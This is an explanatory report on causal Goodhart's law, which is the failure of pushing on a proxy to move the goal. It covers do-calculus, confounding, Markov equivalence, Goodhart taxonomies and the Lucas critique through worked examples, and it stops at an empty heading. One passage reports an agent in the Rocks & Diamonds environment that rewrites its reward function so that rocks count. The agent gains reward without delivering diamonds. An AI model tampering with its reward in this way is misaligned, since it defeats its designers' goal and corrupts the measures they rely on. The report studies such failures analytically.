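# Causal Goodhart: why pushing on a correlate of a goal fails to move the goal

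## Correlation, causation and intervention

A barometer's needle rises with air pressure, and high pressure usually brings clear weather, so a high reading is a fair forecast of sunshine. Pushing the needle up with a finger raises the reading but does not change the weather. Philosophers usually use a storm in this example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, neither of which causes the other, and their correlation disappears once an experimenter sets the dial with a randomising device.

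Many decisions resemble pushing the needle. People who run schools, hospitals, central banks or the training of AI systems want to raise some quantity, the goal (G), which they often cannot observe or control directly. They work instead with a proxy (M), a measurable quantity used in place of the goal, such as an exam mark, a blood test result or the numerical reward used to train an AI system. *Causal Goodhart* is the failure in which someone intervenes to change the proxy and the goal does not change as the correlation between the two had suggested. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind that remark, and this report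 covers the causal one.

Their account distinguishes selection from intervention. A farmer who cuts hay on days when the barometer reads high is selecting. He chooses among days without changing them, so the past correlation between readings and weather still holds, apart from some noise. Someone who moves the needle by hand is intervening, which means setting a variable from outside and cutting it off from its usual causes. A proxy that is excellent for selection can be worthless for intervention, and the record of past readings and weather may not show the difference.

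### Graphs, equations and the do-operator

Reasoning about interventions requires a description of what causes what. The simplest is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The graph for the barometer is needle ← pressure → weather. Pressure is a shared cause, or confounder, and there is no arrow between needle and weather.

Structural causal models, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, add functions and probabilities to the graph. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model by four ingredients: background variables from outside the model, variables inside it, a function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and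 from background variables. Drawing the background values at random and running the functions in causal order produces one complete case. Repeating this many times gives the distribution that a passive observer would see.

The do-operator represents an intervention as a change to the model. do(M = m) replaces the equation for M with M = m and leaves every other equation alone. On the graph, this deletes all the arrows into M and keeps all the arrows out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on the gas, but the meat still cooks. The gas knob stays where it was, because changing the flame affects only what the flame causes.

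The notation do(M = m) assumes that setting M leaves the other equations unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy, or modularity in the language of graphs. do(M = m) therefore does not describe an intervention that also disturbs another mechanism, for example by changing what people expect.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example of the difference between observing a variable and setting it. Two dice are rolled out of sight, and an observer learns only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show one, so the difference must be 0. If someone instead announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 with probability 1/6, the same as without the announcement. In symbols, P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) = 1, while P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) = 1/6.

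### A course that changes nothing

Nobody expects an announcement to change the dice, but a manager might expect a training course to improve performance. Suppose a firm has 200 employees, half of them motivated. Of the motivated employees, 80% take the course and 70% perform well. Of the rest, 20% take the course and 30% perform well. Within each group, the share who perform well is the same whether or not they take the course.

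| | Took the course | Of these, performed well | Did not take it | Of these, performed well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated (100) | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| The rest (100) | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| All staff (200) | 100 | 62 | 100 | 38 |

Those who took the course perform well 62% of the time, and the others 38%. Sending everyone would leave the overall figure at its current 50%, because the course does nothing and the firm would still have 100 motivated people and 100 others. A manager who sees only the bottom row will probably miss this and want to send everyone. The same manager could sensibly use the attendance list for selection, such as picking people for a demanding project.

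As a structural causal model, with Z for motivation and each U an independent random number between 0 and 1, the firm looks like this:

Z = 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
M = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6 Z, otherwise 0
G = 1 if U₃ < 0.3 + 0.4 Z, otherwise 0

The graph has arrows from Z to M and from Z to G, but none from M to G, because M does not appear in the last line. Sending everyone replaces the second line with M = 1 and leaves the other lines unchanged.

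There is a general formula for this surgery. When nobody intervenes, and the graph includes every shared cause, the probability of a complete set of values is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable's value given the values of its parents. An intervention removes the factors that belong to the variables it sets, because those variables no longer depend on their parents. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, state the result, the truncated factorisation formula, as follows:

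P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ) if v agrees with x, and 0 otherwise

Here v is a full assignment of values, x the values that the intervention imposes, and paᵢ the values of the parents of variable i; the product runs over the variables that the intervention does not set. For the firm, the ordinary distribution is P(z) P(m | z) P(g | m, z). (The last factor keeps its m because an analyst does not know beforehand that the course is useless.) Under do(M = m) the middle factor drops out. Adding up over the motivated and the unmotivated then gives the back-door adjustment formula:

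P(g | do(m)) = Σ_z P(g | m, z) P(z)

In the example this is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The observed 62% comes from the same sum with weights P(z | m) in place of P(z): 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The whole error comes from the weights, because 80% of course-takers are motivated, compared with 50% of all staff. The naive comparison therefore includes the effect of this difference in its estimate of the course's effect.

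The adjustment can also recover a real effect. Suppose the course added ten percentage points to everyone's chance of performing well. The raw gap between takers and non-takers would be 34 points (72% against 38%), and the formula would return the true effect of 10 points.

This requires adjusting for the right variables. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of variables is sufficient if it blocks every path between M and G that begins with an arrow *into* M and includes no effect of M. Motivation meets both conditions here. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same case, a job-training programme in which motivated or better-educated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find good work anyway. If education also affects both enrolment and job prospects but the analyst has recorded only motivation, the adjusted figure is still wrong, though it looks as credible as a correct one.

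Each kind of person must also appear in both groups being compared. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. In their model, treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40% of patients, and treatment 1 somewhat fewer, say 30%. In the clinic's records, none of the patients on treatment 0 recover, because all of them are old, while 37.5% of the others do. The correlation therefore has the wrong sign, and a clinic that relied on it and gave everyone treatment 1 would cure 30% of patients when it could have cured 40%. Adjusting for age would not fix the problem, because the formula requires the recovery rate of young patients on treatment 0, and no young patient ever received it.

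### What randomisation does

A randomised trial avoids both difficulties by using a coin flip to decide who takes the course. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as replacing the natural mechanism for the treatment with a source of randomness unrelated to anything else in the system. This removes the arrow from motivation to the course, as the do-operator does, except that M takes a random value instead of the fixed value set by do(M = m).

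With 200 employees, the coin flip sends about 100 on the course, of whom about 50 are motivated. About 35 of the motivated employees and 15 of the others perform well, for a total of 50, and the total is the same in the group that stays behind. Chance will leave the two groups slightly uneven, though less so as they grow. Unlike adjustment, this method works without anyone measuring motivation or even thinking of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a trial of a hypertension drug, education and health insurance normally influence who takes the drug. Assigning the drug by coin flip removes those influences and all others, including any that no one has listed.

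A trial on half the staff still does not strictly settle what happens when everyone takes the course. That inference assumes that one person's attendance has no effect on another's results. Wang and colleagues note that this assumption can fail for vaccines, where one person's risk depends on how many neighbours are vaccinated. It could also fail for a course if managers grade people against each other. The intervention must also be well defined. Wang and colleagues mention obesity as an ill-defined "treatment". Diet, surgery and wasting illness all reduce weight, but they have different consequences for the heart. Many proxies are ill-defined in the same way. For example, "raise the exam mark" could mean teaching the pupil or altering the mark sheet.

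### Which way the arrow points

The back-door calculation relied on a graph, and one would like to read the graph off the data. Often this is impossible. Imagine that the firm kept no record of motivation, so that its files hold only who took the course and who performed well. One story is that the course improves performance. Another is that managers reward good performers with a place on the course. The probabilities fit both, because any joint distribution of two variables factorises in either order:

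P(m, g) = P(m) P(g | m) = P(g) P(m | g)

Sending everyone gives 62% if the first story (M → G) is right, and 50% if the second (G → M) is. Data from a million more employees would make the estimate of the table more precise, but it couldn't distinguish the two graphs, because both reproduce the table exactly.

Graphs that imply the same pattern of statistical independence are Markov equivalent. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gives the standard test, which is that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point to the same variable from two variables with no arrow between them. X → Y and Y → X join the same pair and contain no v-structure, so they are equivalent.

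Recording motivation does not by itself show whether the course improves performance. The true graph is M ← Z → G, in which motivation influences both taking the course and performance. The chain M → Z → G, in which the course makes people motivated and motivation makes them perform, is Markov equivalent to it and can generate every number in the table above. If the chain were true, sending everyone on the course would raise the figure to 62%, and adjusting for motivation would be a mistake because it would remove the effect the course has through motivation. Bareinboim and colleagues build a similar pair from two chains running in opposite directions, X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X, which generate identical data but imply different effects of setting X. The firm can choose between its two graphs if it knows something besides the table, for instance that it measured motivation before the course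 began.

Observational data can settle the direction of some arrows. Suppose promotion depends on performance and on family connections, and that the two are independent across the staff. Among promoted staff they will typically be correlated, since a weak performer who was promoted probably had family connections. Independence that turns into correlation in this way is the mark of a v-structure. If there are no hidden shared causes and no effects that happen to cancel out, it shows that both arrows point at promotion. Deb and colleagues note that orienting the remaining arrows requires either further assumptions or an intervention. *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (2023) illustrates intervention with smoking and discoloured teeth, which are correlated. Forcing someone to smoke would stain their teeth, but whitening their teeth would not change their smoking.

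### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl arranges questions about cause and effect on three levels.

| Level | Expression | A question about the course |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | P(g \| m) | How often do people who took it perform well? |
| Doing (intervention) | P(g \| do(m)) | How often would staff perform well if the firm sent everyone? |
| Imagining otherwise (counterfactual) | P(gₘ \| m′, g′) | Would an employee who skipped it and did badly have done well had she gone? |

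In the last expression, gₘ is the result a person would have had under course decision m, given that their actual decision and result were m′ and g′. The difference between an intervention and a counterfactual is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. You call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is as good as calling tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

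Pearl claims in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues turned this claim into a theorem. For a given structural causal model, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with that model about everything on the lower level also agrees with it about everything on the higher. If doing collapsed to seeing, correlations would determine the effect of every action. The causal hierarchy theorem states that, among all structural causal models over the same observed variables, those with any collapse form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

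The result is stronger between seeing and doing, where collapse never happens. The proof constructs a rival model that produces the same data. If the observed variables show any dependence, the rival model has a single hidden variable drive them all and none affect another, so no intervention on one moves any other. If they show no dependence, the rival model adds an effect that doesn't show up in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of the second case with two fair coins, U₁ and U₂. A patient gets the treatment when the coins match and recovers when U₁ is heads, so treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. In the rival model, a treated patient also recovers when U₁ is tails and U₂ is heads. This never happens in the observed data, because patients with mismatched coins don't get the treatment. But if everyone is treated, recovery rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Intervening on a variable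 can therefore move the goal even when the two are uncorrelated, which is the converse of the problem with the staff course.

Experiments have a similar limit, because even a perfect trial may not show what would have happened to a particular patient without the treatment. Suppose half the patients recover in each arm. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Both models predict the same results for all observations and all experiments. But for every patient who took the treatment and died, the first model implies that the patient would have died anyway, while the second implies that the treatment killed them.

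A causal Goodhart error uses information about seeing to answer a question about doing, and the theorem implies that more data of the same sort cannot correct it. Bareinboim and colleagues add that they have not shown causal inference to be impossible. In the staff course example, the back-door formula could answer a question about doing because the analyst combined the table of results with a graph. The graph relied on the fact that motivation came before the course, which was not in the table.

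## What pushing the proxy does in each causal arrangement

Causal graphs that fit the same data can imply very different effects from an intervention. In each of four small models, cases observed at M = 2 have an average G of 1. Setting M to 2 gives an average G of 0 in two of the models, 1 in the third and −1 in the fourth, because their causal arrows differ.

### Four models with the same prediction

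All variables are normally distributed with mean 0, and all noise terms are independent with variance 1. X, where it appears, and G in the downstream model also have variance 1. In the upstream model, M has variance 2.

| Arrangement | Graph | Equations | Average G when M = 2 is observed | Average G under do(M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | M ← X → G | M = X + noise; G = X + noise | 1 | 0 |
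| Proxy downstream | G → M | M = G + noise | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy upstream | M → G | G = 0.5M + noise | 1 | 1 |
| Confounded cause | M ← X → G and M → G | M = X + noise; G = 2X − 0.5M + noise | 1 | −1 |

For variables like these, the best prediction of G from M is a straight line through zero whose slope is the covariance of M and G divided by the variance of M. Every model in the table has Cov(M, G) = 1 and Var(M) = 2, so the slope is always 0.5. In the shared-cause model, M is the sum of X and an independent part, each with variance 1, and it shares only X with G, so the covariance is 1. In the confounded model, the covariance is 2 Cov(X, M) − 0.5 Var(M) = 2 − 1 = 1.

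In the shared-cause arrangement, a student's keenness (X) affects both how near the front of the class she sits (M) and her marks (G). A student who chose a seat at M = 2 is probably keener than average. On average, half of the 2 comes from X and half from noise, so her expected marks are 1. If the teacher assigns her the seat, the seat is no longer evidence of her keenness. Among students with assigned seats, keenness and marks both average 0.

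An exam mark (M) and the knowledge it measures (G) fit the downstream model. A high mark is evidence of knowledge, but altering the mark sheet doesn't change what the student knows. An example of the upstream model is a dose of fertiliser (M) that a researcher draws at random for each field, with the crop as G. No arrow points into M, so do(M = 2) has no arrow to delete, and observing M = 2 leads to the same prediction for G as setting M to 2.

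The confounded model could describe overtime. Dedicated employees (X) work longer hours (M) and also produce more (G), but the hours themselves tire people and reduce output. Employees observed at M = 2 have an average dedication of 1, so their average output is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the firm orders everyone to work at M = 2, dedication averages 0 and output averages −1. The observed slope of +0.5 is the sum of a slope of +1 due to dedication and a causal slope of −0.5, which is the change in output for each extra unit of overtime the firm orders.

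Back-door adjustment for dedication would recover the causal slope of −0.5. In the shared-cause model the same adjustment gives a slope of 0.

The damage could be much worse than −1. If the goal is G = aX + bM + noise, with M = X + noise as before, the observed slope is a/2 + b. This equals 0.5 for any value of b, provided a = 1 − 2b. With b = 0 this is the shared-cause model, and with b = −0.5 it is the overtime model. With b = −5 and a = 11, cases observed at M = 2 still average G = 1, but setting M to 2 gives an average G of −10. The observed slope therefore puts no limit on the size or sign of M's effect on G.

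The variance of G differs across the four models (2, 1, 1.5 and 3.5) only because every noise term has the same variance. With other noise variances, and a coefficient of 2/7 instead of 1 in the downstream model, all four would produce the same joint distribution of M and G. The results of the interventions would still be 0, 0, 1 and −1.

### Selecting a high proxy and producing one

Scott Garrabrant described the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2017. He announced his later paper with Manheim as a write-up of this taxonomy in *New paper* (2018), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his account of the causal type, either the goal causes the proxy or a third thing causes both, and raising the proxy through a mechanism that does not involve the goal leaves the goal unchanged.

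The effect of raising the proxy depends on how it is raised. A teacher can raise exam marks by teaching, which raises knowledge and, as a result, marks. In the downstream model, this means setting G to 2, after which M also averages 2. The failure requires a way to change the proxy without going through the goal. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* draws this structure as U* → U ← W, where U* is the true objective, U the proxy, and W anything that affects the proxy other than through the objective. Garrabrant had been unable to think of a good example from AI. *Classifying specification problems* offers a simulated environment called Rocks & Diamonds, where the designer wants an agent to deliver diamonds to a goal area. An agent that changes its reward function so that rocks count too gets more reward without delivering more diamonds.

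Garrabrant also gave a test for telling causal Goodhart from the other three types. The failure goes away if one samples cases that happen to have a high proxy, and returns if one makes the proxy high. The four models pass this test. In each, about 8% of cases have M above 2, and those cases have an average G of about 1.32. An employer who hires from the top of the overtime list gets productive people, even though ordering overtime would make the existing staff less productive.

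The test assumes that the selector draws from the same population in which the correlation appeared. Suppose the employer has already shortlisted people of equal dedication. X no longer varies among them, and the candidate with the longest hours is now, on average, the worst choice. In the shared-cause model, M would carry no information about G within such a shortlist. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored shared cause. Because nobody has intervened, they do not count it as causal Goodhart. They consider it similar to the extremal type.

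Basketball illustrates all four types, with height as the proxy and ability as the goal. A coach who puts his players in high heels commits the *causal* error. A scout who signs the tallest candidate will usually miss the best one, because height is only part of ability. This is the *regressional* type, which Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable with any inexact metric. In the *extremal* type, the proxy takes values at which the old relationship no longer holds, as with people who are extremely tall because of a pituitary disorder and can barely run. The *adversarial* type involves someone with different aims, such as a player who exaggerates his height because he knows scouts look for it.

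Selection can therefore fail too. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give a formal treatment of selection alone in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between metric and goal, and represent optimisation as keeping only the cases with M above a threshold m, without changing any case. If G and ξ are both normal and G varies more, then as m grows, the average G of the remaining cases rises without limit, while the correlation between M and G among them shrinks to zero. They call this outcome *benign*. The downstream model behaves in much the same way. The correlation is 0.71 over all cases and 0.37 among those with M above 2, yet the cases above 2 have high G on average.

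In another of their examples, G follows an exponential distribution, and ξ has a heavy tail and tends to be large when G is small. A very high M is then almost always due to a very high ξ. As the threshold rises, the average G of the selected cases falls to 0, the lowest value it can take. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *strong* form of the law. Selecting for high M can thus give a lower average G than choosing at random. Knowing which interventions would change G doesn't explain this result, because selection involves no intervention.

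Garrabrant suggested two remedies for the causal type. One is to select wherever the problem allows it. A programmer who picks an algorithm by its score on test inputs does not change how the algorithm performs, so the causal type cannot arise (although the top scorer among many algorithms has probably been somewhat lucky). The other is to work out the causal structure first and check that the proxy causes the goal. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, doubts that people can do this well. He argues that even randomised trials fall short unless they test every combination of levers, which means 1,024 combinations for ten levers that are either on or off. The objection is strongest where levers interact. A trial of one lever can still show whether that lever affects the goal, as long as the others stay where they were during the trial.

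### Setting a variable other than the proxy

A person who wants to raise M can act on M itself or on another variable. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by which variable the "regulator" (their word for whoever is acting) sets. The table gives a simple model of each case, with noise of variance 1.

| What the regulator sets | Graph | Average M | Average G | Relation of M and G afterwards |
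|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared cause, X = 2 | M ← X → G | 2 | 2 | Independent |
| An intermediary, X = 2 | G → X → M | 2 | 0 | Independent |
| The metric, M = 2 | G → M | 2 | 0 | M no longer varies |

In *metric manipulation*, the regulator sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes grades. Manheim and Garrabrant specify that this affects no other variable, so their case excludes proxies that cause the goal, such as the fertiliser and the overtime. If the teacher changes only some of the grades, the grades become less useful as a measure but not useless.

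In an *intermediary intervention*, the regulator sets a variable that lies between the goal and the metric in the causal chain. For example, suppose a town judges its drinking water by a sample from one tap. The purity of the supply (G) affects the purity of the water at the tap (X), which determines the test result (M). A filter on that tap improves the test result but doesn't make the water from any other tap cleaner. If the chain ran in the other direction, M → X → G, setting X would change the goal but not the metric.

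A *shared-cause intervention* does raise the goal. Setting X to 2 in the shared-cause model gives an average G of 2, twice what a reading of M = 2 predicted before the intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a pair of tests whose scores are correlated, partly because some students are good at taking tests. A teacher who trains test-taking skills changes one of the traits behind both scores. The remaining correlation is due to other factors and will probably be weaker.

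Suppose training moves every student only halfway from her own level of X to 2. The average of X becomes 1, and its variance drops from 1 to 0.25. The average G rises from 0 to 1, so the training has worked. But the correlation between M and G falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and an extra point of M now predicts only 0.2 more G, down from 0.5. M is therefore much less useful for deciding which students need help or whether the training should continue.

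Garrabrant's definition depends on whether the goal moved, while the joint paper defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse. Setting the shared cause is therefore a causal Goodhart effect by the joint paper's definition but a success by Garrabrant's. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the overall outcome need not be worse than if nobody had optimised anything, but they warn that pushing further on the metric may then do less good than before, or do harm.

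Causal Goodhart in Garrabrant's sense can also occur without weakening the correlation. Suppose a lenient examiner adds 2 to every mark in the downstream model. The average mark rises from 0 to 2 while average knowledge stays at 0, which is causal Goodhart for anyone who expected knowledge to rise by 1. The correlation between marks and knowledge is still 0.71, and the marks rank the students as well as before, but a mark of 2 now corresponds to average knowledge. Similarly, training that added 2 to every student's X would raise G by 2 and leave the correlation between the tests at 0.5. Shifting everyone by the same amount neither makes people more alike nor adds variation unrelated to the goal, either of which would weaken the correlation.

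For someone deciding whether to intervene, Garrabrant's question comes first. The joint paper's concern becomes urgent when the same metric is both the target and the measure of progress, as it often is in practice. For example, a school may have improved its teaching but also made its test too unreliable to show the improvement.

### Parents, children, siblings and strangers

Jeremy Gillen and Justin Shovelain sort proxies by their causal relation to the goal, regardless of what the regulator does. A *child* proxy is an effect of the goal. Their example is a water test for a few common contaminants, which fails when the water contains a contaminant it doesn't cover. A *sibling* proxy shares a cause with the goal. For example, skill helps people both pass a hiring test and do the job well, but people can also pass by knowing the questions in advance. Child and sibling proxies correspond to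 the downstream and shared-cause models, where setting M did not improve the goal.

Their *disconnected* proxy has no causal link to the goal. Over two centuries the number of pirates fell while the world grew warmer, but adding pirates would not cool it. Such correlations turn up whenever someone searches through enough variables. They differ from the others under Garrabrant's test because a coincidental proxy is useless for selection as well as for intervention. If M and G lined up by chance in last year's records, picking this year's cases by M will not help.

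A *parent* proxy is a cause of the goal, as in the upstream model. Pushing on it can still fail if doing so harms the goal's other causes. Gillen and Shovelain's example is money as a proxy for happiness. More money makes people happier up to a point, but someone who keeps pursuing it gives up free time and friendships, which are also parents of happiness. The overtime model does not fit any one of the four labels, because overtime is both a parent and a sibling of output, and the two relations have opposite signs.

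*Constructing Goodhart* explains when a parent proxy fails, using the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. Adding machines affects value only through the number of nails, so number is a good guide to how many machines to buy. Changing the mould also affects size, so number is an unreliable guide to which mould to use. A proxy is safe if it is a bottleneck, meaning that every path from the available levers to the goal passes through it.

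Some invented figures show how the failure develops. Let a factory have 100 kg of steel a day.

| Weight of a nail | Nails a day | Worth of one nail | Value of a day's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 10,000 | 2 cents | $200 |
| 5 g | 20,000 | 1.5 cents | $300 |
| 1 g | 100,000 | 0.1 cents | $100 |

Pushing for more nails raises the number of nails throughout, but the value of the output first rises by half and then falls to a third of its peak. A manager who checked after the first change would have found the proxy working well.

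*Constructing Goodhart* also gives a reason to expect trouble in real organisations. In a factory set up at random, the mould is as likely to be too big as too small, and a change that raises one measure is as likely to help the others as to harm them. In a working factory, managers have usually already made the changes that improve one thing without worsening another, so making more nails must sacrifice some size or strength. This need not do harm immediately, since a factory of perfectionists may be making too few nails. But if the pressure continues, the losses will eventually exceed the gains.

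"Make more nails" is as ill-defined an intervention as "raise the exam mark", since a manager can do it by buying machines or by shrinking the mould. The arrow from proxy to goal is real in both cases, but a manager also needs to know whether the lever affects the goal by a route that bypasses the proxy. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, makes a related criticism of the metrics developers use to train and evaluate AI systems. Showing that a surrogate correlates with its target does not show that improving the surrogate will keep improving the target as developers optimize it harder. The talk proposes models with feedback, such as a model of a governor that adjusts an engine's steam supply. The graphs above cannot represent feedback because their arrows never form a loop.

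Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, conclude that a system that learns from causally structured data without taking the structure into account will end up with a proxy that is misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish three structures: the classic confounder, a new one they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each contains a goal, a proxy and covariates, which are the variables the model learns from, and some also contain hidden variables. The covariates are the main addition to the four models above, in which the person acting knew M and could set it. A trained model instead works from a set of inputs, each with its own place on the graph.

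### Whether the failure requires a mistake

All these errors look like mistakes about what causes what. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz's write-up of Shovelain's ideas, states as its key principle that "all Goodhart problems stem from misunderstanding the causal relationships" between what one sets, what one wants and what one measures. It argues that a person who knew every relevant fact about those relationships could work out the expected result of each possible action and choose the best, so only ignorance or a lack of computing power can get in the way.

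Mateusz sorts mistakes by which part of the causal model is wrong. An error of *structure* is a mistake about which variables and arrows exist. One of his examples is the "blue zones", regions famous for how many people live to a great age, supposedly thanks to diet, exercise and company. More recent evidence suggests that many of the reported ages came from poor record-keeping, which left room for fraud. If so, a person who copies the diet is changing something that never caused those reported ages. In an error of *function*, the arrows are right but the formula is wrong, as when a manager expects the value of nails to keep rising with their number. An error of *randomness* is a mistake about the noise, as when someone plans for accidents as if very severe ones hardly ever happened.

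The three kinds differ in importance. In the four models above, noise is added to G, so a person who misjudged its size would still choose the same value of M. But a person who mistook the confounded model for the upstream one would push M in the wrong direction.

The kinds are less distinct than their names suggest. Mateusz lists the supposed benefit of light drinking as an error of function, since the curve relating alcohol to health had the wrong shape. But he explains this by pointing out that many teetotallers have a history of alcohol abuse, which is a missing shared cause and so belongs under structure. An analyst who sees only the two variables cannot tell whether a bad curve comes from a bad formula or an absent variable.

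Manheim and Garrabrant appear to contradict the key principle. They write that causal Goodhart "does not require any uncertainty" or any incorrect understanding of the relationships. In their example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Many windmills in one area slow the wind there, so the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the regulator knows this, calculates the slowdown correctly and builds exactly the right number. The regulator's own action has still broken the earlier relationship, but the regulator expected this and would do nothing differently.

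Whether this is a counterexample depends on when the law applies. For Manheim and Garrabrant, it applies whenever optimisation destroys a statistical relationship, even if an expert does this knowingly. Mateusz defines a Goodhart *failure* as a change in the goal that falls short of expectations and shows, in hindsight, that one should have intervened differently. The windmill case is not a failure in this sense, because no expectations are disappointed. He calls the collapse of a correlation under pressure a Goodhart *problem*, so a failure is a problem that nobody has dealt with. His key principle is about problems, so the windmills refute it, but it would still hold if restricted to failures, apart from the exception he allows for limited computing power.

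The principle still holds, but largely by definition. If a failure is a disappointed expectation, and a person with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power has accurate expectations, then such a person can fail only through bad luck. We learn little else about the world from the principle. It is useful in practice for sorting failures, because a missing arrow calls for a different remedy from a wrong curve.

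Manheim has not held to a single view. The joint paper goes on to say that causal Goodhart effects come from mistaken or missing understanding of causes, or from simple lack of foresight, which is hard to reconcile with its remark about uncertainty. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, from the same year, he writes that causal Goodhart "is always a mistake of understanding". Ashton agrees in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, defining the law as an error of causal inference in which agents try to influence variables that are correlated with their goal but do not reliably cause it.

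Some of this confusion comes from the word "Goodhart". *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional type hardly fits the usual statements of the law. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height is as good a measure after scouts adopt it as it was before. The post proposes reserving the name for failures that go beyond the error to expect from any imperfect measure. That proposal fits the overtime example, since no allowance for noise would lead a firm to expect output of −1. It would exclude the windmills, at least when the regulator has done the calculation.

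An intervention can also change the causal structure, so that a graph that was correct beforehand is wrong afterwards. Manheim reserves the causal type for this situation. He thinks acting on a graph that was mistaken from the start leads to the regressional or extremal type. His example is a regulator who removes a bird that eats crops, without considering that the bird also eats other pests. Suppose each bird eats 1 kg of grain a season, along with insects that would have destroyed another 3 kg. A farmer who knows only about the grain expects to save 100 kg by removing 100 birds, but loses a net 200 kg.

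Mateusz describes these as cases where the agent's own action breaks the model, but adds that strictly speaking this is impossible. An intervention on a graph leaves its other mechanisms alone, so if they seem to change, the graph is missing something they depend on. The farmer's graph is missing the insects. If we add them, with an arrow from birds to insects and another from insects to grain, do(birds = 0) gives the 200 kg loss without any change of structure. The original graph worked only while there were enough birds to keep the insects down. The farmer's harvest records might never have shown this, because there were birds in every year they covered.

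## The Lucas critique and policies that change people's expectations

When people act on what they expect the government to do, economic records from a period with only one policy don't show how people would act under another. The farmer's records have the same kind of gap. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the large statistical models of his day therefore could not predict the effects of a new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but he thought this was irrelevant to whether they could be used to choose policies.

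### From decisions to equations

The models he criticised have the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy (output, prices and so on), x contains outside influences such as tax rates, ε is random noise, and θ is a list of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, an economist puts the planned values of x into the equation, keeps θ unchanged, and computes the result.

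Lucas objected to keeping θ fixed. The equation summarises the decisions of many people and firms, each doing what seems best in their situation. Nearly all of these decisions depend on what they expect to happen. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine needs some view of next year's taxes and prices, and it bases that view partly on how the government has behaved so far. If the government adopts a new policy and firms notice, their expectations change, which changes their decisions and the numbers in θ. An economist who keeps θ fixed assumes that people will still expect the old policy under the new one.

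Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment shows how large the error can be. Suppose a machine costs $100, interest is 14% a year, and the machine loses 15% of its value each year. Leaving aside taxes on profit, using it for a year costs the firm $29. A permanent 10% credit reduces the purchase price to $90, but it also reduces the machine's resale value next year, because buyers can get new ones at a discount. The yearly cost falls only to $26.10.

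Now suppose that each credit lasts one year and the gaps between credits average five years. A firm that buys while the credit is on pays $90 and a year later owns a machine valued at full price, so its cost for the year is $17.60. In a year without the credit, the cost is $30.70, because the credit may return next year and reduce the machine's value. Switching the credit on therefore lowers the cost by $13.10, about 4.5 times the $2.90 from a permanent credit. Lucas obtained the same ratio for the effect on investment. The standard estimates of the time treated every credit as permanent, so he concluded that they could understate the stimulus from a temporary one several times over. He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce the ratio somewhat.

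The models forecast so well because forecasters re-estimated their equations often and lowered the intercept when recent predictions had all been too high. These adjustments let a model follow slow changes in θ after they begin, but they do not help predict how θ will change under a policy that nobody has tried.

### Raising inflation to 6%

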